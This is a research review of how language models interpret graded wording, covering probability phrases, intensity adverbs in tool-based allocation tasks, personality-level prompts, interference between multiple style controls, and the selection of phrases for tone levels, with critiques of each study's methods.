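*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) tested 17 probability phrases. A typical prompt gave the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asked the model for the probability that they would. The researchers compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 phrases and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median was 15 points from the human median for "likely" and 10 points for "unlikely", but matched it for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (2026), an article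 from the researchers' university, reports that the later journal version found significant differences for 13 phrases. It adds that GPT-4 often put "likely" near four-fifths, while people put it at about two-thirds.

Another experiment from the same year suggested closer agreement. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024) tested people and then GPT-4 on 23 phrases in investment and medical advice. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the result: GPT-4 differed from people about as much as people differed from each other, or less. The two experiments' results are compatible because people disagree so much about these phrases that a model can differ clearly from the group's median and still be closer to it than many individuals are.

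Tang's question asks for the model's own estimate after reading the statement, so a model that rates the launch improbable might give a low number even if it interprets "probably" correctly. Belem's group separated the model's estimate from its interpretation of the word by asking about the speaker. Their sentences had the form "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and the question was how probable Sonia thought rain was.

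First, 94 people gave numbers for 14 expressions, which appeared in statements that nobody could check, such as one about how many pets a stranger's boss has. A model's score for each answer was the percentage of people who had given the same number. Always choosing the most common human answer would score 27.6. Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 scored 24.4, while individual people averaged 17.6. Seven of the ten models beat the average individual, partly because the score rewards typical answers and the models' answers varied much less than people's.

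The researchers then switched to general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. The speaker's words didn't change, so the numbers shouldn't have either. But the six best models' answers averaged 7 points lower for false statements. A model that can identify Lima as the capital of Peru, for example, tends to rate a speaker who calls this "likely" as more certain than one who says the same of a wrong city. People showed a much smaller difference.

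The effect was concentrated in the word "possible", for which the difference between true and false statements was 49.5 points, compared with about 6 for "uncertain". If both figures cover the same models, "possible" alone accounts for about half of the seven-point average over 14 expressions, which is another reason to leave it out of a conversion table. The bias also appeared with a further set of 400 science statements, where nine of the ten models showed it, by between 6 and 17 points.

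In June 2024, Belem's group also had ChatGPT write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists believed a claim was "probable". The headline used "conclude" for the claim that humans are the main cause of climate change, but "suggests" and "possible" for the claim that early vaccination increases the risk of autism. Many editors would approve of that caution, but it means that the effect of "probable" on the output depended on what the model had already learned about the subject.

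Petridis and colleagues tested newer models but presented the words without speakers or statements, so their results do not show whether this effect has shrunk.

In 2024, Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 turn numbers into words. They gave it twenty measurements, such as heights, and asked it to pick a phrase for the chance that the next one would fall in some range. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on a measure of order, but only because it gave the same phrase to every question in a series and the measure did not penalize ties. Its score dropped steeply on a stricter measure. More recently, GPT-5.4 did far better on a similar task in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*.

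### Ten intensity words in an instruction

Tabach tested how Claude Haiku 4.5 acts on intensity words instead of how it defines them. The model controlled how a group of architects divided their time among three tasks, and the shares had to add up to 100%. It received an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and set the shares by sending numbers to a software tool. Only the intensity word changed between conditions. Tabach ran each word 30 times, in fresh sessions, at each of two randomness settings. The experiment had 6,620 runs in total, including runs that also varied the starting share and a few controls with exact numbers.

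With randomness at zero, the median shares were as follows:

| Word | Median share for innovation |
|---|---|
| moderately | 45% |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60%, 65% or 70% |
| dramatically, drastically | 70% |

The rank correlation of 0.845 is between the shares and six levels of strength that Tabach had assigned to the words. The order is roughly right, but "moderately" ranks below four words that Tabach considered weaker. Tabach suggests that Haiku interpreted it as advice to be moderate. Increasing the randomness spread out the answers but did not separate the weak words, and the correlation fell only slightly, to 0.834.

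It is less clear why four words gave exactly 50%. Tabach calls the figure a hedge, since the midpoint is the least committal answer. But the experiment didn't test an instruction without an intensity word, so 50% may be Haiku's response to any request for more innovation. The instruction also left out the current share, and "slightly more" has no correct answer without a starting point. When the prompt stated a current share between 0% and 10%, the rank correlation rose above 0.91. Some of the compression in the table may therefore come from the missing information rather than from how Haiku interprets the words.

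Tabach did not test people on the task either. Respondents in Earp and colleagues' survey clearly distinguished "slightly" from "somewhat" when they rated words on a scale, but they might still set the same share for both words if they had to manage architects.

### How the starting value came to outweigh the word

In the second part of the experiment, the prompt stated the current share and then asked for an increase, as in "I would like to slightly increase innovation." Tabach tested each of the ten words with ten starting shares, from 0% to 89%.

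To compare the influence of the word and the starting share, Tabach ranked all the resulting shares from lowest to highest and applied the Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether some groups have higher ranks than others. Epsilon squared, the proportion of the variation in ranks that the grouping explains, was 0.782 with the runs grouped by starting share and 0.079 with the runs grouped by word. The first figure is about ten times the second, though they come from separate tests and are not parts of one total.

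The tenfold difference mostly reflects how widely Tabach varied the two factors, so it doesn't prove that the words had lost their meaning. Suppose a model always added 1 percentage point for the weakest word, 2 for the next, and so on up to 10 for the strongest. Each word would have a fixed meaning, but with Tabach's ten starting shares, the starting share would still explain 99% of the ordinary variance in the final share and the word only 1%, because the starting shares are so far apart.

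The size of the changes is better evidence. When the starting share was 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to median shares about 40 points higher than the weaker ones did. At 50% the difference was 5 points. At 75% all ten words gave a median of 80%, so "drastically" added the same five points as "slightly". The fixed-meaning reader would have kept the same difference between the words at every start.

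Some narrowing makes sense, because a team that already spends 75% of its time on innovation can't add another 40 points. But Haiku sometimes went up to about 91% from a start of 89%, so it could have gone well past 80% from 75%, which left room for a difference.

When Tabach split the data by starting share, the word explained 65.3% of the variation in ranks for starts of up to 25%, and the starting share explained 12.5%. For starts from 32% to 75%, the word explained 6.5% and the starting share 88.0%. This reversal fits the shrinking differences, but Tabach chose the dividing point after seeing the results, and the starts in the upper group are also further apart. A program that works mostly in the lower part of a scale might get useful distinctions from words that have little effect in the upper part.

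### Small changes, refusals and a push to the ceiling

At a start of 89%, Haiku stopped adjusting the size of its changes to the word and began to choose between different kinds of response:

| Word | Response in 30 runs at zero randomness |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly, moderately | small increase every time |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | no change in any run |
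| dramatically | no change in 29 runs |
| drastically | no change in 2 runs, otherwise a median of 91.2% |

In 121 of the 300 runs, Haiku made no change and wrote a reply instead of using the tool, typically pointing out that the shares had to add up to 100%. It may have declined because "considerably" implies a sizable increase and there wasn't room for one. As Tabach suggests, "drastically" seems to have worked more like "as much as possible", which a model can always attempt.

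Near a limit, a stronger word can produce less change than a weaker one. A program that replaced "slightly" with "considerably" because the first word had too little effect would get no change. Swapping the near-synonyms "dramatically" and "drastically" changed the result from a refusal to an increase. More randomness reduced the number of refusals, but 103 remained.

These results come from one small model doing one artificial task, and only with requests for increases. Haiku might treat "slightly decrease" differently, or might not refuse if the shares did not have to add up to a fixed total. Tabach's experiment also doesn't show whether stronger models released since then behave the same way. It does show that designers can't assume a word has the same effect everywhere on a scale.

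### Why a correct stated meaning does not guarantee a matching action

Part of the problem is in the instruction and would remain with a perfect reader. Suppose a model says that "slightly" means 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 and "drastically" means 80. It then has to increase a share, and it can apply those numbers in at least three ways:

| Rule | Slightly, from 20% | Drastically, from 20% | Slightly, from 75% | Drastically, from 75% |
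|---|---|---|---|---|
| add that many percentage points | 30% | 100% | 85% | impossible |
| add that percentage of the current share | 22% | 36% | 82.5% | impossible |
| add that percentage of the remaining room | 28% | 84% | 77.5% | 95% |

All three rules respect the stated meanings, but from the same starting value they give results between 36% and 100% for "drastically". Asking a model what "slightly" means therefore doesn't reveal which rule it will use. Probability words avoid this difficulty when the question asks for a probability, because the word and the answer are on the same scale. Haiku's behavior at 75% fits none of the three rules, since each keeps "slightly" and "drastically" well apart.

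A model can also have the right information and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, in a separate query, that the way it had chosen was blocked.

The researchers also estimated how much value the model lost by not choosing the action that best fitted its own information. On their scale, letting it reason first reduced the loss from 0.467 to 0.268. The first figure is shaky because it relies on an estimate of the model's preferences that predicted only 29% of its actions before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a similar "knowing-doing gap". Gemma 2 27B had to score options using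 a standard rule that gives a bonus to those tried least, then choose based on the scores. It got the calculation right in 89% of its written reasoning, but the paper presents the task as an example of models failing to act on what they know.

Models' decisions can draw on information that their stated probabilities leave out, but this gap is smaller in stronger models. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a decision about the patient. If the stated probability reflected everything the model used, adding the decision should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them, but only slightly for the strongest models.

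*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found the same trend with a broader test. The researchers asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. The researchers estimated a single degree of belief from a model's answers to some of the questions, then used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

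Weaker models were much less predictable. Some seemed to draw on one underlying belief but convert it into numbers differently from one question to the next. Their decisions could preserve order without being calibrated in level, meaning that they moved in the right direction as the belief rose but switched at the wrong level.

These experiments concern beliefs about events, and a model may handle an instruction like "slightly more formal" differently from a diagnosis. Still, they suggest that the meaning a strong model gives for a word predicts its actions better than the meaning a weak model gives.

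When models use probability words to describe their confidence in their own answers, the words don't always match human meanings either. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected average human values for 115 probability expressions. They then had models answer questions and state their confidence in words, and used the human values to predict which answers were correct. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. They were worse than chance for GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, where the answers it worded more confidently were more likely to be wrong. The cause may be GPT-4o's poor estimates of its own accuracy rather than its understanding of the words, in which case teaching it better definitions would not help.

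Petridis and Tabach both tested Claude Haiku 4.5, but one used probability words and the other used intensity words. For a direct comparison, researchers would use the same words in two separate sessions. They would ask the model what number "slightly" stands for in the first, and tell it to increase something slightly from a stated value in the second. Because Haiku's actions changed so much with the starting share, the second session would need several starting values, including some close to the limits.

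## Experiments that ask for graded style and personality

Tabach's model answered each instruction with a number, which needed no further measurement. When a model answers with text, researchers have to measure how strongly the text shows the requested style or trait. They have used personality questionnaires, software trained on people's writing, and other language models as judges. Graded instructions look more effective on some of these measures than on others.

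### Nine levels of personality

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, graded the Big Five traits that psychologists use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions) and openness to experience. They collected 104 adjectives in opposite pairs and combined them with qualifiers from questionnaire scales. For the pair "silent" and "talkative", the nine levels are:

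| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | extremely silent |
| 2 | very silent |
| 3 | silent |
| 4 | a bit silent |
| 5 | neither silent nor talkative |
| 6 | a bit talkative |
| 7 | talkative |
| 8 | very talkative |
| 9 | extremely talkative |

Each prompt attached the same qualifier to every adjective in a list. At level 4 of extraversion, for example, the model had to respond as someone who is "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent" and so on, with a short biography that included details such as a love of gardening. The repetition emphasizes the degree, so a single "a bit" in a longer prompt may work less well.

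The model then took a questionnaire of 300 statements, such as "I am the life of the party." For each statement, the researchers recorded which of the five possible answers the model gave the highest probability. The model saw each statement separately, so its earlier answers could not influence later ones. Trait scores ran from 1 to 5. With five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies, each model took the questionnaire 2,250 times.

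The average rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.80 for eleven of the twelve models. The researchers also measured the distance between the median scores at levels 1 and 9, which can be at most 4.00. The table below gives averages over the five traits for nine of the models. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

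| Model | Rank correlation | Distance, one trait set | Distance, all five traits set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.94 | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.97 | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.94 | 2.73 | 1.25 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 2.95 | 1.87 |
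| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 3.54 | 2.52 |

Model size affected the distance much more than the correlation. Flan-PaLM 8B kept the levels in order almost as well as the 540B version, but it covered little more than half as much of the scale. Mistral 7B Instruct, which is not in the table, reached the 0.80 mark, but its average distance was only 0.78. Its median extraversion at the "extremely" high setting was 3.10, barely above the neutral score of 3.

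Stronger models had similar problems with particular traits. GPT-4o mini's rank correlation for openness was 0.97, yet its median score was only 3.38 when the prompt described someone extremely curious and extremely imaginative. If the middle level gave a score near 3, the four phrases from "a bit" to "extremely" raised the score by less than 0.4 points in total.

### All five traits at once

In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues set every trait to "extremely" low or "extremely" high in the same prompt and tested all 32 combinations. Every model in the table covered less of the scale than in the first experiment. GPT-4o lost 29% of its range and Llama 2-Chat 70B lost 58%, so a table of phrases that works for one trait may not work when the program adds others. The researchers tested only the extremes, so it is unclear how well "a bit" and "very" would work in combination.

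The loss of range varied by trait. GPT-4o mini's range for extraversion hardly changed, from 3.59 to 3.42, while its range for agreeableness fell from 3.10 to 1.59. The researchers suggest that extraversion is easier because people write about it often and in many ways. Llama 2-Chat 13B did particularly badly with neuroticism. When the prompt asked for an extremely low level, the median score was 3.79, which is above neutral.

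Some of this interference may arise because certain qualities tend to occur together in people and in language. The Big Five traits are weakly correlated in people, so some of the 32 combinations describe unusual characters. Chang and colleagues similarly note that requests to make a text "more formal and longer" are common, while requests for "more formal but shorter" are rare. A model has probably seen far fewer examples of the second combination.

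A model can also change qualities that the prompt doesn't mention. Chang and colleagues call these changes side effects and measure them separately from errors in the requested quality. Suppose a user wants to raise a text's reading difficulty score from 0.3 to 0.6 and keep its length score at 0.5. If the output scores 0.7 on both, the model has overshot difficulty by 0.1 and caused a side effect of 0.2 on length. A rank correlation for difficulty would not detect the side effect. The researchers reduced the overall error by training a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs, but side effects remained.

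### From questionnaires to written posts

A model can do well on the questionnaire without being able to write in character. If the prompt describes someone as "extremely talkative", agreeing with a statement about being the life of the party requires little more than recognizing that the two descriptions are similar. Gregory Serapio-García says that a chatbot's questionnaire answers can be very agreeable while its behavior in a real task is aggressive, even with the same prompt. The comment appears in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a St John's College, Cambridge news article about the later version of the study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*.

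The researchers therefore had four of the models write Facebook status updates from the same 2,250 descriptions. They scored the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, software that estimates personality from text and was trained on people's social media posts. The average rank correlations with the requested levels were lower than for the questionnaire:

| Model | Questionnaire | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 0.68 |
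| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The biggest drop was for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B, from 0.96 to 0.47. Some of the difference may be due to the software, since people's personalities are also hard to estimate from text. Earlier research found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's questionnaire scores and estimates from their writing. The corresponding figure for the four models was 0.67, but that does not mean the models were more consistent than people. The prompts pushed the characters to both extremes of every trait, and a wider spread of levels raises a correlation even if the software is no more precise.

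The researchers chose status updates partly to discourage models from copying adjectives out of the prompt, but some copying still occurred. One of Flan-PaLM's sample posts for high openness includes the sentence "I'm pretty adventurous and spontaneous", and "spontaneous" is among the adjectives for that trait. The sample for low openness is an argument about liberals and welfare, probably because the list for that setting includes "socially conservative". A designer who used that list to create an unimaginative character could also get unwanted political opinions.

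*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a trait in the prompt generally raised it in English dialogues. The increase was clear for openness and neuroticism but less so for conscientiousness and agreeableness, perhaps because chat models are already conscientious and agreeable by default. In the Facebook experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o's best result was for agreeableness, with a correlation of 0.89. That experiment also asked for low levels, which require a large change from a normally polite model.

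A model's personality scores can depend on the format of the questionnaire. *FATE-5* (2026), a study of continuous personality control, cites work in which models' estimated personalities changed substantially when the models had to choose between statements instead of rating each one. A designer who wants a certain level of warmth in customer emails should therefore measure warmth in those emails.

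### Two graded requests in one prompt

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested three pairs of writing qualities: humor and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and formality and assertiveness. They chose pairs whose qualities people can easily tell apart, so that a user could reasonably want a lot of one and little of the other. The main experiments used three open models (Llama 11B, Gemma 12B and Qwen 14B) and three tasks: arguing for a claim, continuing a short story, and turning structured data into a description. Each task had 75 inputs.

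The prompts stated the level as a numeral, such as "1/4", and explained in words only that 0/4 meant the quality was absent and 4/4 meant it was maximally present. The study is therefore evidence about graded instructions and how they interfere with each other, but not about intensity words.

For each input, a model wrote five texts, one per level. GPT-4.1 then compared them two at a time and chose the one with more of the quality. The number of comparisons each text won gave a ranking, which the researchers correlated with the intended order. With five texts and no ties, Spearman's formula simplifies to:

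ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 20

Swapping two neighboring texts lowers the score by 0.1, so an average of 0.9 is equivalent to one such swap in every set of five. Random orderings average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The researchers measured control of each quality alone and then added the second one in two ways. In the fixed condition, all five texts had the same requested level of the second quality. In the random condition, each text had its own randomly chosen level. For humor in the structured data task, the results were:

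| Model | Humor alone | Persuasiveness fixed | Persuasiveness random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 11B | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

For example, the prompt for one of Llama's published arguments, on online privacy, specified no humor and a persuasiveness of 3/4, but the text compared modern life to the television show *Big Brother*, "minus the cool prize money".

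The fixed condition gives clearer evidence of interference because the requested persuasiveness is the same for all five texts. In the random condition, persuasiveness varies between texts, and the judge may find a very persuasive text less funny even if the writer followed both instructions. This could explain some of the additional loss in the random condition, but it is less likely to explain the loss in the fixed condition.

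Interference also depended on the level of the second quality. In the structured data task, Gemma's control of assertiveness was 0.95 when assertiveness was the only quality requested, and between 0.85 and 0.87 when formality was also set at 2/4 or higher. With formality at 0/4, it fell to 0.28. A designer who tested only moderately formal text would miss this drop. Testing every combination of two five-level qualities takes 25 settings, compared with 10 for testing each quality separately, and a third quality raises the number of combinations to 125.

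Clarity was hard to control even alone:

| Model | Arguments | Stories | Structured data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 11B | −0.02 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Llama's results for arguments had a standard deviation of 0.52, so they look like random orderings. The low levels may be the problem, because they require confusing text and developers train models to be clear. Alternatively, the five texts may have been too similar in clarity for GPT-4.1 to rank them reliably. The description task leaves especially little room for variation, since one of its inputs contains only a basketball player's name, the word "team" and "Georgia". Adding politeness made Gemma's results on this task worse. With politeness at 4/4, its average correlation for clarity was −0.44, so texts meant to be clearer tended to rank as less clear.

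*From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting, also reports that requested qualities commonly conflict, and that the output often favors one at the expense of another. Labroo and colleagues tested no model larger than 14B, and GPT-4o, the strongest model in the personality experiments, dates from 2024. Models from late 2026 may well show less interference. But in both studies, some of the strongest models still lost control when they had to follow several graded requests, so interference is worth testing for.

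### What a high rank correlation can hide

As Tabach's experiment showed, compression can coexist with a high rank correlation. If a model produces only a few different outputs for the nine levels of personality, the highest possible correlation depends on how much of the variation between levels survives the grouping:

highest possible correlation = √(variance of the group averages / variance of the levels)

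For example, a model might have one output for levels 1 to 4, which average 2.5, and another for levels 5 to 9, which average 7. The variance of these averages, weighted by the number of levels in each group, is 5. The variance of the nine levels is 6.67, so the highest possible correlation is √(5/6.67), or 0.87. With the best grouping in each case, the limits are:

| Different outputs for nine levels | Highest possible rank correlation |
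|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 1.00 |

A model that can only switch between low and high therefore passes the 0.80 mark easily. Such a model could match GPT-3.5's average correlation of 0.87 on the questionnaire, but reaching GPT-4o's 0.97 requires about four distinguishable levels. For the Facebook posts, all four models' averages are below 0.87, so the averages alone don't show whether the models wrote differently for "a bit talkative" and "extremely talkative". They may have done so, with errors in the software lowering the correlation.

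With five levels, the highest possible score for a model that produces only two distinct outputs is also 0.87. Llama's score of 0.73 for humor in structured data, before the researchers added persuasiveness, could therefore have come from a model that either jokes or doesn't, with no degrees in between.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of the steps. Llama's five sample arguments for increasing levels of persuasiveness all begin with the same words and make much the same case. If a judge detected tiny differences in the right order, the correlation would be 1, but a reader might not notice any change. Four similar texts followed by a very different fifth could get the same perfect score. Anyone designing a program that moves one level at a time needs to know how much each step will change the text.

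One test in *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for testing how controllable generative models are, checked level calibration by requesting formality as a number from 0 to 1. A 14B version of Qwen had a mean error of about 0.25. If the requests were spread evenly over the scale, always writing at 0.5 would have given about the same mean error. The formality of Qwen's outputs could still have risen with the requested level, because overshooting can cancel the accuracy gained by moving in the right direction.

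### When a model is the judge

Comparing texts in pairs avoids some errors caused by the order in which a judge sees them. In preliminary tests, Labroo and colleagues had other models rank all five texts at once. One of them, Qwen 72B, put the first text it saw in last place for 67% of the humor sets, compared with the 20% expected by chance. For the main experiments, they therefore showed GPT-4.1 each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge always favored the first text, each text would win once and the pair would count as a tie.

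Averaging does not help if the judge and the writer share a misunderstanding. The judge compared texts for "formality" using a prompt that did not define the word. Language models learn from much of the same material, so two of them may both treat long words as formal, or exclamation marks as funny, when many people would not. The correlation would then measure agreement between models rather than the effect on readers.

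The prompts asked the writers for an argument that "incorporates the concept", which could also be misread as a request to discuss the concept as a topic instead of expressing it through style. In the researchers' sample comparison for formality, both texts argue against identity checks on social media, partly by saying that the checks would make online life too formal. A judge that counts mentions of formality could rank such texts in the intended order even if their tone were the same.

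Labroo and colleagues ran a small check of GPT-4.1's rankings against human judgment. Three people each looked at six rankings, one per quality, and gave a full point for agreement and half a point for partial agreement. The total was 14 out of 18. Because the participants saw GPT-4.1's ranking first, some may have accepted an order they would not have chosen. A stronger test would have people rank the texts before seeing GPT-4.1's order, and then compare the two.

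## Experiments that change the wording of the same level

A model may respond differently to wordings that most people would accept as equivalent, such as "happy", "very happy" and "joyful" in a request for a cheerful reply. In Tabach's experiment, "dramatically" led to a refusal, while its near-synonym "drastically" led to an increase. Zhou and colleagues conducted the main study of this problem for written text. They measured many phrases for the same quality and looked for the ones that produced the levels they wanted.

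### Ten phrases out of twenty

The study covers five qualities: anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. The researchers divided each quality into ten levels, from 0 to 9. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 300 questions for each quality, and every prompt asked for a three-sentence answer in a tone or style described by a phrase.

Each quality has 20 candidate phrases, ranging from one extreme to the other. The happiness list starts with "despair" and "miserable", passes through "content" and "cheerful", and ends with "blissful" and "nirvana". Some candidates are strange instructions, such as "imperial", "divine" and "transcendent" at the end of the formality list.

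The Elo ratings for most of these qualities come from GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that the higher-rated answer wins:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A difference of 100 points means the higher-rated answer has a 64% chance of winning a comparison. The anger levels were about 140 points apart, so an answer typical of one level should beat an answer typical of the level below about 69% of the time. "Let's work on this issue together" is typical of the lowest level and "I won't tolerate this madness!" of the highest. When people judged pairs of answers, their choices closely matched these predictions. Ratings based on GPT-3.5's judgments matched people's choices less well. For conciseness, the researchers counted words instead of using a judge.

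They then selected ten phrases for each model. The model answered a separate set of questions with all 20 phrases, and a program searched for the ten phrases with the lowest value of:

(level error + spread) / (range of ratings × relevance)

The level error is the average distance from the intended level, the spread is the standard deviation across questions, and relevance is the share of answers that GPT-4 Turbo considered relevant to the question. A set of phrases therefore scores badly if it produces answers with the right tone that don't address the question.

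### Three sets of phrases for GPT-4

Zhou's group compared three ways of getting the ten phrases. The first was to select them on the model itself. The second was to select them using only the other five models in the study, which were GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The third was a fixed list of adverbs for all qualities, from "extremely not" to "extremely". GPT-4's level errors were:

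| Quality | Selected on GPT-4 | Selected on other models | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |

The paper doesn't give a unit for these errors, but they are probably steps on the ten-level scale. They can't be Elo points, because the anger ratings alone span more than 1,200 points. If the unit is steps, a model that ignored the phrase and always wrote at the middle of the scale would have an error of 2.5. GPT-4's error was far lower with its own phrases, but with phrases from other models it was almost that high for understandability.

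The formula for the error also contains a mistake. The text describes an average over the ten levels, but the formula adds up the ten errors without dividing by ten. The reported figures are almost certainly averages. If 0.45 were a sum, GPT-4 would have missed each happiness level by only 0.045 steps on average, which is implausibly accurate. Its answers to different questions at the same level varied by 1.33 steps, so even ten perfect phrases would miss by about 0.06 steps by chance on 300 questions.

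The average error for conciseness is 7.17, but a model whose answers all stay within the intended range can average at most 7.0, by landing at the far end of the scale every time. Some of GPT-4's answers must therefore have been longer or shorter than the scale allowed for, which is possible because a word count has no upper limit. This makes conciseness a poor guide to how much a fixed list increases the error for other qualities. Without conciseness, the average errors are 0.60 for GPT-4's own phrases, 1.42 for the transferred ones and 1.63 for the fixed list.

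GPT-4's error also rose more than any other model's when it was given phrases from other models. Across all six models and five qualities, these phrases increased the error in 26 of 30 cases, but the median increase was only 0.26 steps. The average increase was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.13 for the 13B version of Llama 2. Much of the increase for the three strongest models came from understandability, where each one's error rose by more than 1.6 steps.

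Selecting phrases improves the average level but barely reduces the spread. For happiness, GPT-4's spread was 1.33 with its own phrases and 1.31 with the fixed list. If the answers are roughly normally distributed around levels one step apart, about 30% of the time an answer at one level will be less happy than an answer to a different question at the level below.

### Why a phrase works for one model and not another

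For a formality of 3, the best phrase for GPT-4 was "highly inappropriate", while the best one for Llama 2 70B was "neutral". The two phrases are far apart on the list of 20 candidates, where "highly inappropriate" is the second least formal. Some models needed the phrases in a different order.

Zhou's group did not test why this happens, but the example suggests two causes. Developers train chat models to be polite, so a request for something "highly inappropriate" may produce only a mildly informal answer, and how informal depends on the training. The word "neutral" presumably produces something close to the model's normal style, and models differ in how formal they are by default.

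Phrases also don't transfer well between qualities. A fixed list assumes that "very" has the same effect on "happy", "formal" and "concise", but these adjectives differ in strength and in how much further they can be intensified. A list made for one quality can also go beyond adverbs and use words that express both the quality and its degree, such as "elated" or "terse".

However, the fixed list was unusually bad because half of it consisted of negated adverbs. Prompts therefore described the desired tone as "very not happy" or "a little bit not angry", which people rarely write. A list with ordinary opposites, such as "very sad", might have done better, so the experiment probably makes using the same adverbs for everything look worse than it is.

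GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, because it was both the judge and one of the models under test. GPT-4 is likely to rate an answer it wrote to be "quite angry" as quite angry. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the relevance scores, but it applies equally to the ratings for tone and style.

### Model size and activation steering

One of the paper's two main conclusions is that larger models may be worse at this kind of control. As evidence, Zhou and colleagues write that the level error of Llama 2 steadily decreases as the model gets larger. A smaller error would mean better control, so the evidence contradicts the conclusion, and neither matches the results:

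| Quality | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Happiness | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Formality | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Understandability | 1.55 | 1.63 | 0.70 |
| Conciseness | 1.11 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

Only anger shows a steady trend with model size, and larger models did worse on it. On average, the smallest and largest models did equally well. But Chang and colleagues found that size helped in their rewriting task, where the typical error in the amount of change fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version.

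The other main conclusion is that choosing phrases works about as well as activation steering, which changes the model's internal state instead of the prompt. The evidence for this conclusion is stronger. The researchers selected steering strengths the same way they selected phrases and tested both methods on the three smallest models. Level error was lower for phrases in 12 of 15 comparisons, and averaged 1.22 for phrases and 1.59 for steering. Steering was much more consistent for conciseness, with a spread of 0.76 to 0.92, compared with 2.68 to 3.62 for phrases. Researchers have since developed better steering methods, so the result doesn't settle which approach is better now.

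### Words that strengthen and words that weaken

Most conversion tables need both weak and strong adverbs, and models may understand one kind better than the other. Gao, Ding and Liu (2025), in *MASP*, tested 11 models on six adverbs in English and Chinese. A typical item stated that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, then asked whether it follows that a plant of some other height is "very tall" or "slightly tall". The researchers varied that height from 60 to 140 cm to see where each model began to accept each phrase.

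Strong adverbs worked as expected, with both people and models requiring a taller plant for "extremely tall" than for "tall". For "slightly tall", people's acceptance peaked at moderate heights such as 110 cm and then fell, but the models became more likely to say yes as the plant grew. Gao and colleagues conclude that models fail to understand weakening adverbs.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because people and models did different tasks. People gave a lower and an upper limit for the height of a "slightly tall" plant, while models were given one height at a time and decided whether "slightly tall" followed from it. A 140 cm plant is at least slightly tall, so answering yes is defensible, and the study's answer key sets no upper limit for "slightly". Even so, a model that interprets "slightly formal" as "at least slightly formal" would overshoot the weak levels of a conversion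 table, so the result is a good reason to measure those levels first.

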